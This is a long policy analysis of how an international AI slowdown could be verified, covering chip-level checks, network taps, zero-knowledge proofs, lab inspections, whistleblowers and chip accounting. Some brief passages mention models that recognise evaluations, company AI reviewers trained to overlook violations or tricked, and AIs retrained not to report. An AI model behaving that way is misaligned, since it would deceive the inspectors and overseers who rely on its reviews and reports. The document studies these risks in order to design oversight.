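Cankaya argues that checking inference may not require slowing it down. The prover would record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model is spread over the chips, the software versions and the number of requests the chips process together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With this information, a different kind of computer can imitate the original chip's rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model with four billion weights, using a program that isn't optimised for speed. Frontier companies write much of their own low-level software, and someone would have to reproduce the behaviour of each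 piece.

The MIRI draft and Plan A both allow some training, so they would also need checks on it. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in training software that developers have tuned for speed. Its method instead compares gradients and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment. The paper also reports that some older checks allow margins wide enough for a cheater to exploit, especially when the verifier repeats a long stretch of training at once. For a treaty, a 5% slowdown is probably better than a margin that both sides would have to argue about.

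*Training Witnesses* (2026) has the prover record hashes as training proceeds, so the verifier only has to trust some hashing steps that take little compute, not the whole training run. However, the method gives the verifier the model's full starting state, which no government would hand to a rival, so rivals would have to run this check in something like the sealed room. The taps would also be harder to build for training, because the racks send each other huge gradients. The taps would have to handle that traffic or surround the entire cluster, which is why Cankaya suggests starting with inference.

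### Whose machine repeats the work

A verifier that supplies the machine used to repeat the calculations knows exactly which program ran. It can still be hard to tell whether an unfamiliar program includes some hidden training, but allowing only programs and models on an approved list mostly avoids that problem.

But the verifier's machine then handles the prover's weights, algorithms and user conversations. If data leaked out at one kilobit a second, stealing the weights would take centuries, but stealing a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds.

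A machine that belongs to the prover removes that danger, but the verifier can't rely on it to show what code ran, because it might just play back the recorded answer. The verifier can be sure only of what it can observe from outside, such as how much data went in and out and how long the machine took.

The sealed room is meant to give the benefits of both. Each side relies on its own cluster, and no cluster can send anything out unless the others agree. Nuclear arms control offers some precedent in CIVET, a system that analyses radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. Cankaya accepts that the room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the datacentre, since leaking even a few bits to the verifier could matter. But the room would hold perhaps three racks, so it is small enough to guard closely.

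Each side also needs fast AI chips to repeat the calculations, and may not trust any that it can buy. Cankaya proposes controlling them with a very simple trusted device. The device gives the fast chip the request but not the prover's claimed answer, then compares the chip's answer with the prover's. A corrupted chip can't copy an answer it hasn't been given, so the easiest way for it to pass is to do the calculation. China could then use Nvidia chips to check American calculations without having to trust Nvidia to report the result correctly.

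Even so, the room would require a government to let a rival's computer process some of its most sensitive data inside its own building. Intelligence agencies might well refuse, whatever the engineers tell them.

### Jobs too small to be training

Reuter and colleagues look for a check that a prover-owned machine can perform. Their paper, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, defines a property that inference has naturally and that, they argue, frontier training can't have. A workload is compartmentalised if it splits into separate jobs, and each job meets three limits:

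- its input is smaller than a set size
- its output is smaller than a set size
- producing the output from the input takes less than a set amount of calculation

Before work begins, the prover commits to a fixed package of model weights and inference code. Every later output must be reproducible from that package and the job's input. The verifier only needs to know that the package hasn't changed and that each sampled job stays within the limits, so it never looks inside the package.

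Inference passes easily. A very long conversation of a million tokens takes up about two megabytes, and the model needs no other input to answer it. A training run on a trillion tokens, which is small by frontier standards, needs about a million times as much input and calculation.

The obvious trick is to cut the training into a million steps and present each one as a separate job, but each step begins from the weights the previous step produced, which aren't in the frozen package. To make a step reproducible, the prover would have to count the current weights and the optimiser's data as input. For a large model such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, these together come to 10 or 20 terabytes, up to ten million times the two-megabyte limit.

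This also addresses the weak point in the sampling formula, because no single job can be large enough to contain a training run. Reuter and colleagues argue that even training algorithms designed to defeat the test would fail it. The gap of six or seven orders of magnitude leaves a wide margin, though existing methods already compress updates more than a hundredfold. The margin is smaller for fine-tuning, because some methods leave the main model unchanged and train a small add-on that may take up only tens of megabytes. Reuter and colleagues claim to rule out frontier training runs, not every small improvement to an existing model.

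Like caps and wipes, compartmentalisation can't stop a secret site from training on ordinary answers. It probably also needs some form of memory wipe, because the verifier has to be sure that the machine repeating a job started with only the frozen package. Lucid Computing's design builds on the same idea but leaves out re-computation, so it is simpler to install but can only slow training down.

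### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. The prover runs a public program on a question x and secret weights w, and gets an answer y. It then produces a file that lets anyone confirm that the program turns x and w into y, without learning anything more about w. The verifier's machines never handle the weights. However, standard versions reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which companies may also want to keep secret.

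Producing these proofs is slow. According to the system overview, a program called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens. That is roughly 2,000 times as long as the processing should take. An informal test in 2026 tried to prove a chip's exact arithmetic, including rounding, and took over a million times as long as the original calculation. The models in that test were tiny, so fixed overhead may have inflated the figure.

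A simpler version of the proof that used whole numbers was about ten times faster. But its answers differed slightly from the chip's, and allowing for those differences would let a prover hide about 0.3 bits in every token, around a tenth of the information in the text. Clymer wants re-computation to cut hidden communication below 0.01%. If both figures are shares of the same traffic, the faster proof would allow about a thousand times more hidden communication than that limit.

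Proofs can be useful despite their million-fold overhead because the verifier can wait until an answer exists before deciding whether to demand a proof of it. If a datacentre uses 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, it can prove one token in every billion. A cheater could then expect to get about a billion false tokens past the verifier before being caught. If each hid a few bytes, together they would carry a few gigabytes, which is less than one compressed update for a trillion-weight model.

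That estimate may be too low. A commenter in the online discussion asked specialists, who said a proof might have to cover every earlier token in the conversation, because a model uses all of them to choose the next. In a conversation of 10,000 tokens, each proof would then take about 10,000 times as much computation.

The tester replied that models save intermediate results for each token to avoid reprocessing the conversation. If the prover commits to these results at each step, a proof only needs to cover the latest step. But in a large model, the saved results for one token take up about 30 kilobytes, and one false step can falsify all 30. A prover could therefore hide about 30 terabytes in a billion false steps.

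The tester still considered this tolerable, but it seems more worrying than that, because 30 terabytes is enough for about a thousand compressed updates of the kind that trained Covenant-72B. These proofs probably need to be combined with a bandwidth cap, which would limit how fast the data could leave.

Cankaya's own figures, based on zkLLM, are more encouraging. In the fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none of the proofs failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet. That estimate assumes that the chip time needed for a proof grows with the square root of the model's size, a trend that nobody has tested far beyond 13 billion weights.

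Software mistakes are another concern. A programmer first has to translate the calculation into a long list of mathematical conditions. If one is missing, the prover may be able to prove a false statement, and the proof will look valid. Programmers have made this mistake in other uses of the technique.

Proving a whole training run is harder still. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) disputes the common view that such proofs are impractical at frontier scale, and estimates that a proof of concept would take about 36 months.

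### Features inside the chip

All these methods examine a chip from outside. It would be simpler to have the chip keep a record of its own work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat this as one of six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself:

1. security features inside AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors that measure things like power use, combined with re-computation to see whether the declared work adds up to the total
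4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

The last three depend on people and need little new technology. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, but sensors alone may be easy to fool. In an informal test, Anthropic's Fable model trained a small neural network on a chip while making the power draw trace the outline of a reclining man. The training was real, and Fable changed only the size and order of the calculations. A cheater could presumably make training look like a more ordinary workload.

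On-chip verification begins with secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign certificates that describe what it computed. A certificate might state that a particular model came from particular code and data. A related feature, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted while a program that both sides have approved works on it. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests on a model.

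According to Baker and colleagues, these features offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing because nobody has to infer it from the outside. Unlike taps, they could also limit covert compute if chips needed regular licences and the verifier withheld them from undeclared chips. But a hostile verifier could use the same power to switch off legitimate work, so the parties might require several approvals before anyone could use it.

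The security record is mixed. Baker and colleagues describe a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in features of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Designers can do better when they try. The iPhone's secure boot, which hobbyists used to defeat regularly, now holds up much better. But a flaw in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing millions of AI chips would be extremely expensive.

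Harack and colleagues, whose Oxford report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, also find that the feasibility of verification depends on how secret the work is. Confidential computing on chips such as the H100 can already support some verification of low-sensitivity calculations on a limited scale, but the most sensitive calculations need much stronger security.

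Rivals also have other reasons to distrust certificates signed by each other's chips. Nvidia installs the secret keys in its chips, so a Chinese verifier would have to consider whether Nvidia might give copies to an American datacentre, which could then sign false certificates. An American verifier would have the same worry about Huawei. Publishing a chip's design wouldn't prove that the chip can be trusted, because the finished chip might differ from the design. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components. Even an electron microscope would probably miss the change.

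Nuclear arms controllers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to the system overview they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. An AI chip is far more complex, with tens of billions of transistors. One review cited in the overview found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes surrounding AI chips with safeguards built from open designs that anyone could audit, and strong enough to resist tampering by a state. The parties could jointly update the rules the safeguards enforce, for instance to change a limit on the size of training runs. That flexibility would make the safeguards more useful than any fixed restriction, but they require new hardware and inspection of the factories that make it. There has been little visible progress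 since the report.

A chip could also have one model's weights built permanently into its circuits. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers this possible in theory but unlikely to suit an industry that keeps releasing new models.

### Who is building it, and how far they have got

Amodo Design does much of the practical work in this field, which is still very small. Besides working on memory wipes, it has compared different types of network tap and is testing whether glass splitters work reliably on the fastest datacentre cables. If they do, engineers could tap the links between racks at a reasonable cost, as checks on training would require.

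Much of the rest is design work by nonprofits and universities, including MIRI, Oxford and RAND, an American research institute where several of Baker's co-authors work. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) describes a workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people spent several days drawing up plans for treaty verification. A broader meeting in May 2026, hosted by the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, attracted more than 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). By August, *Time* magazine had published *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an article about the "small group of engineers" involved.

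The field is short of money, and Cankaya thinks it also lacks a shared idea of what to build. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed a verification consortium, which could help with that. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, pay for the research, and that AI companies volunteer for trials. The companies have some reason to agree because, as Fortune reported in July, they want neutral, government-backed rules that would hold all of them to a slowdown at the same time.

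By late 2026, the main techniques had reached very different stages:

| Technique | Stage | Published estimate of time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Taps that copy network traffic | Demonstrated, in commercial use | None needed |
| Taps that rival states could both accept | Design only | Cankaya's target is weeks or months |
| Exact repetition of inference | Prototype, on a small model | None |
| Sealed room with rival clusters | Design only | Cankaya's target is weeks or months |
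| Compartmentalisation | Design only | None |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Prototype, up to about 13 billion weights | None |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a frontier training run | Design only | About 36 months to a proof of concept |
| Confidential computing on current chips | Demonstrated, but not secure against states | None |
| Custom chips for verification | Design only | Six to ten years |

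Cankaya set the timescales of weeks and months as design requirements because a treaty might be urgent. He assumes that the parts are available and the design has already passed its tests, but those tests haven't happened. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until much more research is done.

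The last two estimates come from Peigné and colleagues, who favour the cryptographic route. Counted from their June 2026 paper, these estimates put a proof of concept for training in mid-2029, the same year the governments in *AI 2040* make their deal. Custom chips would follow between 2032 and 2036.

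## Inspectors inside AI companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, argues that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for new technology, because the United States and China could send inspectors into each other's AI companies. The essay calls this whole-lab inspection and credits the idea to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. It is a form of what Shih and colleagues call oversight-based verification, which they distinguish from approaches that use proofs or infrastructure.

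### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could go anywhere in the offices and datacentres and question anyone who works there. They could also read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and telemetry (its records of what the chips are doing). The authors compare this to what a company's head of information security can see, except that inspectors couldn't operate anything.

This access would let inspectors check rules about what compute is used for, which meters and caps can't do. A power meter can give the same reading whether an AI agent is redesigning its successor or fixing a customer's website. An inspector could check which of the jobs that use the most compute are research into better AI. Under the proposal, inspectors would also limit how long agents work unsupervised, track how much compute the company uses to run models for itself, and make sure that no AI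 starts a training run or approves a release.

Inspectors could also check post-training, in which developers take a model already trained on a vast amount of text and train it further on chosen tasks, such as writing code or operating a computer. Sensors detect much the same calculation whatever the task, but inspectors could read the training data to see which skills it targets. An agreement could therefore allow post-training for medicine or for resistance to misuse and forbid it for AI research. Inspectors could also test the model before and after post-training, and block its release if it had improved too much.

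The testing is less reliable. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that the field lacks evaluations that work on models able to recognise a test. Inspectors can use a score to justify a closer look, but not to determine whether the company broke a rule.

### Whether the logs are complete

The paper predicts that inspectors would need little more than a login, because most AI companies already keep the relevant records. It says they record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and automate work, and save logs of their experiments to track compute.

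Read-only access stops inspectors from altering the records, but the company runs the logging system and can still alter them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists hidden code and doctored logs among the ways to defeat inspections, along with doing the work at an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. Scher mentions one remedy, a cryptographically signed ledger of the company's code, which would make later rewriting obvious but would not expose an entry that was false when it was signed.

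Under the essay's proposal, inspectors wouldn't depend on any single record. A fake job would have to match the telemetry, the code, the messages about it and what engineers say when an inspector questions them at their desks. This is a strong safeguard when a government inspects its own companies. But Panda warns that people who draw on nuclear history tend to confuse checking that activity inside a country stays civilian with checking that another state is keeping an agreement. The essay does this too when it extends domestic inspections to other countries. A company that lies to its own government faces subpoenas and employees who can call the regulator. In an international inspection, the government itself may be lying, and it can use its intelligence service to write false records and its police to make employees cooperate.

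### Whether anyone could read them

If a company's 5,000 staff each wrote 50 messages or documents a day, of 100 words each, they would produce 25 million words a day. A full-time reader gets through perhaps 100,000, so the inspectors would need 250 people for the correspondence alone. At Lucid's estimate of 100,000 tokens a second, a single rack of AI research agents would produce about 6.5 billion words a day, which would take 65,000 people to read.

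The authors want AI to do the reading, with people following up on whatever it flags. They suggest using either the company's own AI agents or outside ones that the inspectors trust. The company could train its own agents to overlook things. An outside model would have to run inside the company, on hardware that both sides accept, because sending the text elsewhere would expose the company's secrets. Scher adds that inspectors must confirm that the review happens every time it should and that nobody has tricked the reviewing model. Auditors are already struggling in less adversarial settings. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

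Inspectors could keep the work manageable by examining only the largest jobs. That would probably be enough to find a frontier training run at a declared site, but it would miss small experiments. A site with 100,000 chips can run 12,500 eight-chip experiments at once. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

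### Whether the secrets are already lost

The authors accept that whole-lab inspection would expose trade secrets, but argue that there is little left to protect. Researchers change employers, publish papers and post breakthroughs on the company's chat system, and a rival state can get secrets by bribing or threatening insiders or by hacking the network. Scher partly agrees, noting that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, and that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

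Yet American companies and officials act as if they have a lot to lose. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes how both groups were clamping down in November 2026 on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. The clampdown covers both chips and tokens, the output of American models. Chinese developers would presumably need that output less if they already had their American rivals' methods.

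Inspectors with a login could also read a company's secrets faster and more completely than a rival could steal them. They would see failed experiments, which would save a rival from repeating them, and they might see customers' data and secret government work. An inspector with a good memory could leave with a description of a new training method, and Cankaya's sealed room is meant to stop even a short description from leaking.

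Handing American methods to China would also weaken the pause. If those methods are six months ahead and efficiency triples every year, they would make hidden Chinese chips about 1.7 times as productive (the square root of three). The gain would come only once if research then stopped.

One reply is that the rival would catch up through espionage anyway. That may well be true of training methods, but it is much less convincing for customers' data and classified projects, which a company would want to move elsewhere before the inspectors arrived. A state could use this good reason for moving some work as an excuse to move the rest out of the inspectors' sight.

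### Whether rivals would let each other in

Mass unemployment, terrorists armed by AI and runaway agents would hurt both the United States and China, whichever one built the system responsible. The authors therefore expect each government to want to inspect the other's AI companies. They think China would have a strong incentive to accept a mutual audit if the United States offered one and slowed down at home. Panda agrees that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, but that is also a reason to doubt that solving the technical problem would help much.

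The exchange would be uneven because the leading country would reveal more than it learned. Daley similarly argues that a country likely to fall behind may welcome monitoring in general, while a leader that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to take part. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Whole-lab inspection might therefore suit Beijing, since its inspectors would be reading American code, but Washington might refuse it for the same reason.

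AI companies have been cautious even with visitors they invited. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton responded with conditions for the arrangement (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Companies would presumably be more reluctant to admit officials from a rival state, although a government can order them to.

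If a country refused access or later withdrew it, the proposed fallback is export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. These measures might slow that country down, but they are a substitute for an agreement and would verify very little.

### Staff who talk

Large AI projects need hundreds of people, which makes a secret hard to keep. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built the datacentres or supplied the parts. If 500 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. With 30 people it would be 26%, and if the state picked 30 loyal people with a 0.1% chance each, it would be 3%. Real decisions to report aren't independent, but the example shows why a small,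 well-vetted team is a serious problem for verification that relies on staff reporting violations.

A state can also monitor employees' phones and block their messages. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the verifier guards. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so a long visit wouldn't expose a whistleblower. Inside, employees could read the company's declarations about their own work, on a computer whose screen neither government could see. An engineer unaware of a violation might still notice that the declaration gives the wrong number of chips for a project.

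*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, includes whistleblower protection among the ways to verify AI development because it lets employees credibly confirm their employers' claims. Financial rewards also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher puts its payments since 2010 at over $2 billion. According to Wasil and colleagues, three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement.

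Those three reported a bank to their own government. An engineer who reports a secret state project to a rival power risks being tried for espionage, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rewards also attract false accusations, and Baker and colleagues would pay only once an accusation is independently confirmed.

Interviews can expose people who are trying to hide something, because a group of liars has to tell a consistent story. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but this would make it harder for the researcher to answer frankly. Scher also sees some value in research on lie detection, even though scientists haven't shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues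 decline to recommend better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

Resident inspectors are a third option. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They learn how a site normally runs, which helps them notice changes, but they can still miss a great deal. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The leak had gone on for years with resident inspectors on site, and the operator later accepted that its employees had misled the regulator.

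All these methods get weaker as AI takes over the work. A project run by a dozen people and a million AI agents has only a dozen people who might disclose a violation. Baker and colleagues expect some human managers, overseers and maintenance staff to remain, and raise the possibility of training the AIs that do engineering work to report violations. A state could retrain those AIs not to report, but the people who did the retraining would be potential whistleblowers.

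### What access has achieved

Whole-lab inspection seems plausible largely because of the precedent of nuclear arms control, in which Americans and Russians entered each other's bases to count warheads. Under the New START treaty, each side could make 18 inspections a year. The host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. This practice, in which the host limits what inspectors see but still lets them verify what they came to check, is called managed access.

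Counting warheads under the treaty worked because the number of warheads reveals little about how to build one. The treaty didn't give inspectors access to the laboratories that designed the warheads or to the designers' letters. Inspecting a whole AI lab would be closer to that kind of access.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can call for a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse, though Scher notes that nobody has ever used this right. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant could still take samples from the tanks and pipes, but at an AI company most of the evidence is on the computers. The host can also take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the site, which is longer than the roughly 70 hours 10,000 H100s would need to finish a run of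 10²⁴ FLOP.

Managed access at an AI company would therefore have to filter information instead of covering objects. Wasil and colleagues suggest letting inspectors confirm that no unauthorised training is taking place without showing them exactly what the chips are doing. Scher describes software that would screen code inside the company and release only its findings, for example that a file contains a new training algorithm. That could work for narrow questions, but rules about purpose are harder to verify, because an inspector who wants to know why a team ran an experiment needs to see much of the team's other work.

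For more than four years after the Gulf War, Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors who were visiting its sites. Import records and an insider's defection, rather than the visits, led to its admissions. Inspectors repeatedly visited a plant called al-Hakam, which Iraq said made animal feed but which had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. Iraq admitted having an offensive programme only in July 1995, after inspectors found that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. The following month, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then handed over a mass of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

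Inspectors can also lose their access. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 START treaty as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement, and notes that Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty, accusing the United States of violating it.

In an earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Mauricio Baker concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of AI verification to a level that nuclear arms control has handled successfully. But that preparation includes developing secure, affordable and privacy-preserving ways to check hardware once inspectors have access. Baker also recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once there is political will. Whole-lab inspection might work well as that first system.

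### Limits on AI research

The MIRI draft treaty would restrict research because better algorithms and data keep reducing the number of chips a project needs. Scher, its lead author, asks how anyone could check such a ban and leaves open exactly which research it should cover. The draft's ban on work that endangers verification could cover research on decentralised training, including much of the work on DiLoCo.

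Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, then at the 10% level the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.12 (3^0.1) each year instead of 3. The draft's limit of 16 chips would then take ten years, instead of one, to shrink to about five. Scher calls the guess speculative, and the benefit would be smaller if those who continued were the most capable researchers.

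Small experiments are the main difficulty. Eight H100s are half of what the draft would let anyone keep without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want more chips.

The paper catalogues 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranks those in each group by an informal judgment of costs and benefits:

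| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review by AI | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous technology | 3 | Preventing AI that can automate the banned research | Keeping existing algorithms and data secret |

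Scher left out the least promising ideas, so a mechanism with a low rank may still be useful. Approved models come last in their group, which is awkward because bandwidth caps, memory wipes and re-computation all work best with a list of approved models. Scher ranks them there because nobody can reliably show what a model is unable to do, and because the closest precedent, software that blocks the copying of films and music, has a poor record.

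Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at finding covert projects. For declared organisations, the paper favours automated checks of code and of what people ask AI models to do. Another promising check is to review declared training runs for new methods. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a large declared cluster. If reviewers found a method in the training code that nobody had used before the ban, they would have evidence of forbidden research somewhere. The check fails if the team has enough hidden chips for the large run too.

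Scher considers secret datacentres the hardest problem, and automation makes it worse because a covert project needs chips but hardly any experts once AI can do the research unaided. However, close surveillance of AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. Some of the 28 mechanisms could help a government suppress legitimate research or persecute its opponents. Scher is also unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban.

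### Compared with a power-down

Suppose a government orders a company to use 1,000 declared chips for a month-long forbidden run. If the chips had been powered down, the operator would have to break seals to start the run, and it would stand out on the meters. If the datacentre were still working under whole-lab inspection, the government would need to disguise the run convincingly as a permitted job and find perhaps a few dozen people who could keep quiet. Inspectors might well catch them, but there is no good way to estimate how likely that is.

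If a team instead spent the month using pen and paper and a few exempt chips to invent a more efficient training method, inspectors at a powered-down site would have no reason to notice. Whole-lab inspectors might read about it in the team's messages.

| | Power-down | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What it can check | Whether declared chips have power | The purpose of training, research and use of agents |
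| If a company deceives its own government | Strong | Fairly strong |
| If the state organises the deception | Strong at declared sites | Probably weak |
| What a rival learns | Number and type of chips, cabling | Code, methods, messages, perhaps customers' data |
| Ordinary AI services | Stop | Can continue |

The two arrangements could work together. With the datacentres off, no AI agents would be filling the logs, so the inspectors would mainly have to follow what people were doing. But they would also lose most of the AI they had counted on to help with the reading. Neither arrangement covers a project that the state keeps outside its declared companies and datacentres. To cover such projects, the whole-lab proposal relies on chip accounting, backed by satellite images and electricity records.

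## Estimating and limiting covert compute

Inspectors do not know where to look for an undeclared datacentre, and searching a thousand warehouses without finding one would not rule out one elsewhere. A verifier can at best put an upper bound on covert compute, with a confidence level, such as "we are 90% sure that the other side has hidden fewer than 200,000 H100-equivalents".

A search that finds nothing makes it less likely that a hidden site exists. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden site with 10,000 chips, and the verifier's methods would find such a site 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5% (0.04 ÷ 0.84). Further searches that found nothing would lower it more, but never to zero. The result depends on the 80% detection rate, which nobody has measured for sites that a government was trying to hide.

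A verifier can count the chips that factories have made and work out how many are missing. It can also look for buildings where missing chips might be running.

### From the factory to the rack

Chip accounting is ordinary bookkeeping:

missing chips = working chips made − chips broken or scrapped − chips declared

The count of chips starts with wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make them. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 of the largest AI chips, and the yield is the share that work. At an 80% yield, 100,000 wafers produce 4.8 million working chips. If the true yield is 82%, they produce 4.92 million, so an error of two percentage points leaves 120,000 chips uncounted. Yields change as engineers fix defects, and chipmakers guard the figures closely.

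Parts suppliers' sales offer a way to check the chip count. An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory mounted beside it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins it to the chip. If each chip takes five stacks, the extra 120,000 chips would need 600,000 extra stacks, which should show up in the memory makers' sales. TSMC also makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief, so most of the count depends on one company's records. This makes counting easier, but an error in those records would affect nearly all of the count.

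Chips go from the factory to server makers and then to cloud companies, which may resell them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites press reporting that a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or may have been somewhere Nvidia didn't count. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

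Chips also break, and a party that wants to hide working chips can report them as scrap. The agreement can counter this by requiring owners to hand over broken chips so that inspectors can match the serial numbers. This doesn't help with chips discarded before the agreement.

Declared chips are the easiest entry to check, because inspectors can count them. A complete set of accounts might look like this, with invented figures for a stock of about 20 million:

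| Entry | H100-equivalents | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips made | 21.0 million | ±210,000 (1%) |
| Broken or scrapped | 0.8 million | ±80,000 (10%) |
| Declared and counted | 19.9 million | ±40,000 (0.2%) |
| Missing | 0.3 million | ±230,000 |

The last uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other three, because independent errors partly cancel. The verifier would conclude that between about 70,000 and 530,000 H100-equivalents are missing. If all three errors were in the same direction, they would add up to 330,000, and the missing stock could be anywhere from zero to 630,000. Even if the accounts balanced perfectly, the verifier couldn't rule out a hidden stock of 230,000. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with "material unaccounted for", which is rarely zero even at a plant that has diverted nothing.

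The verifier also needs to know which types of chips are missing to estimate their combined computing power. Epoch counts an A100 from 2020 as about a third of an H100, and a recent B200 as about two and a half. A hundred thousand missing chips could therefore be equivalent to about 32,000 H100s if they were all A100s, or about 250,000 if they were all B200s.

### Why the error grows with the stock

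Random mistakes barely matter in a count this large. If clerks got one entry in a hundred wrong, and were as likely to add a chip as to drop one, the mistakes would nearly all cancel, leaving a typical net error of around 450 chips in a stock of 20 million.

A mistaken yield doesn't cancel, because it applies to every wafer. Neither does a false scrap rate or a smuggling route that nobody has noticed. These errors are a percentage of the total, so they grow along with it:

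| World stock (H100-equivalents) | 5% error | 1% error | 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 50 million | 2.5 million | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 200 million | 10 million | 2 million | 200,000 |

The first row is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock around the end of 2025. The last is what the AI Futures Project assumes for the start of 2029 in its scenario. To keep the uncertainty below 100,000 chips, a verifier would need to estimate the stock to within 0.5% in the first case and 0.05% in the last. This is a real disadvantage of Plan A, which lets monitored compute grow for years. Plan A acknowledges that the burden on verification grows with the stock.

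A freeze on chip production would stop the error in estimates of the chip stock from growing. Tracking each new chip by serial number from the factory to a monitored building would mostly do the same, because new chips would then add very little uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the parties did this well, they would only need to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement began. Starting early is therefore valuable, since every year of untracked production adds chips that someone must later trace through old invoices.

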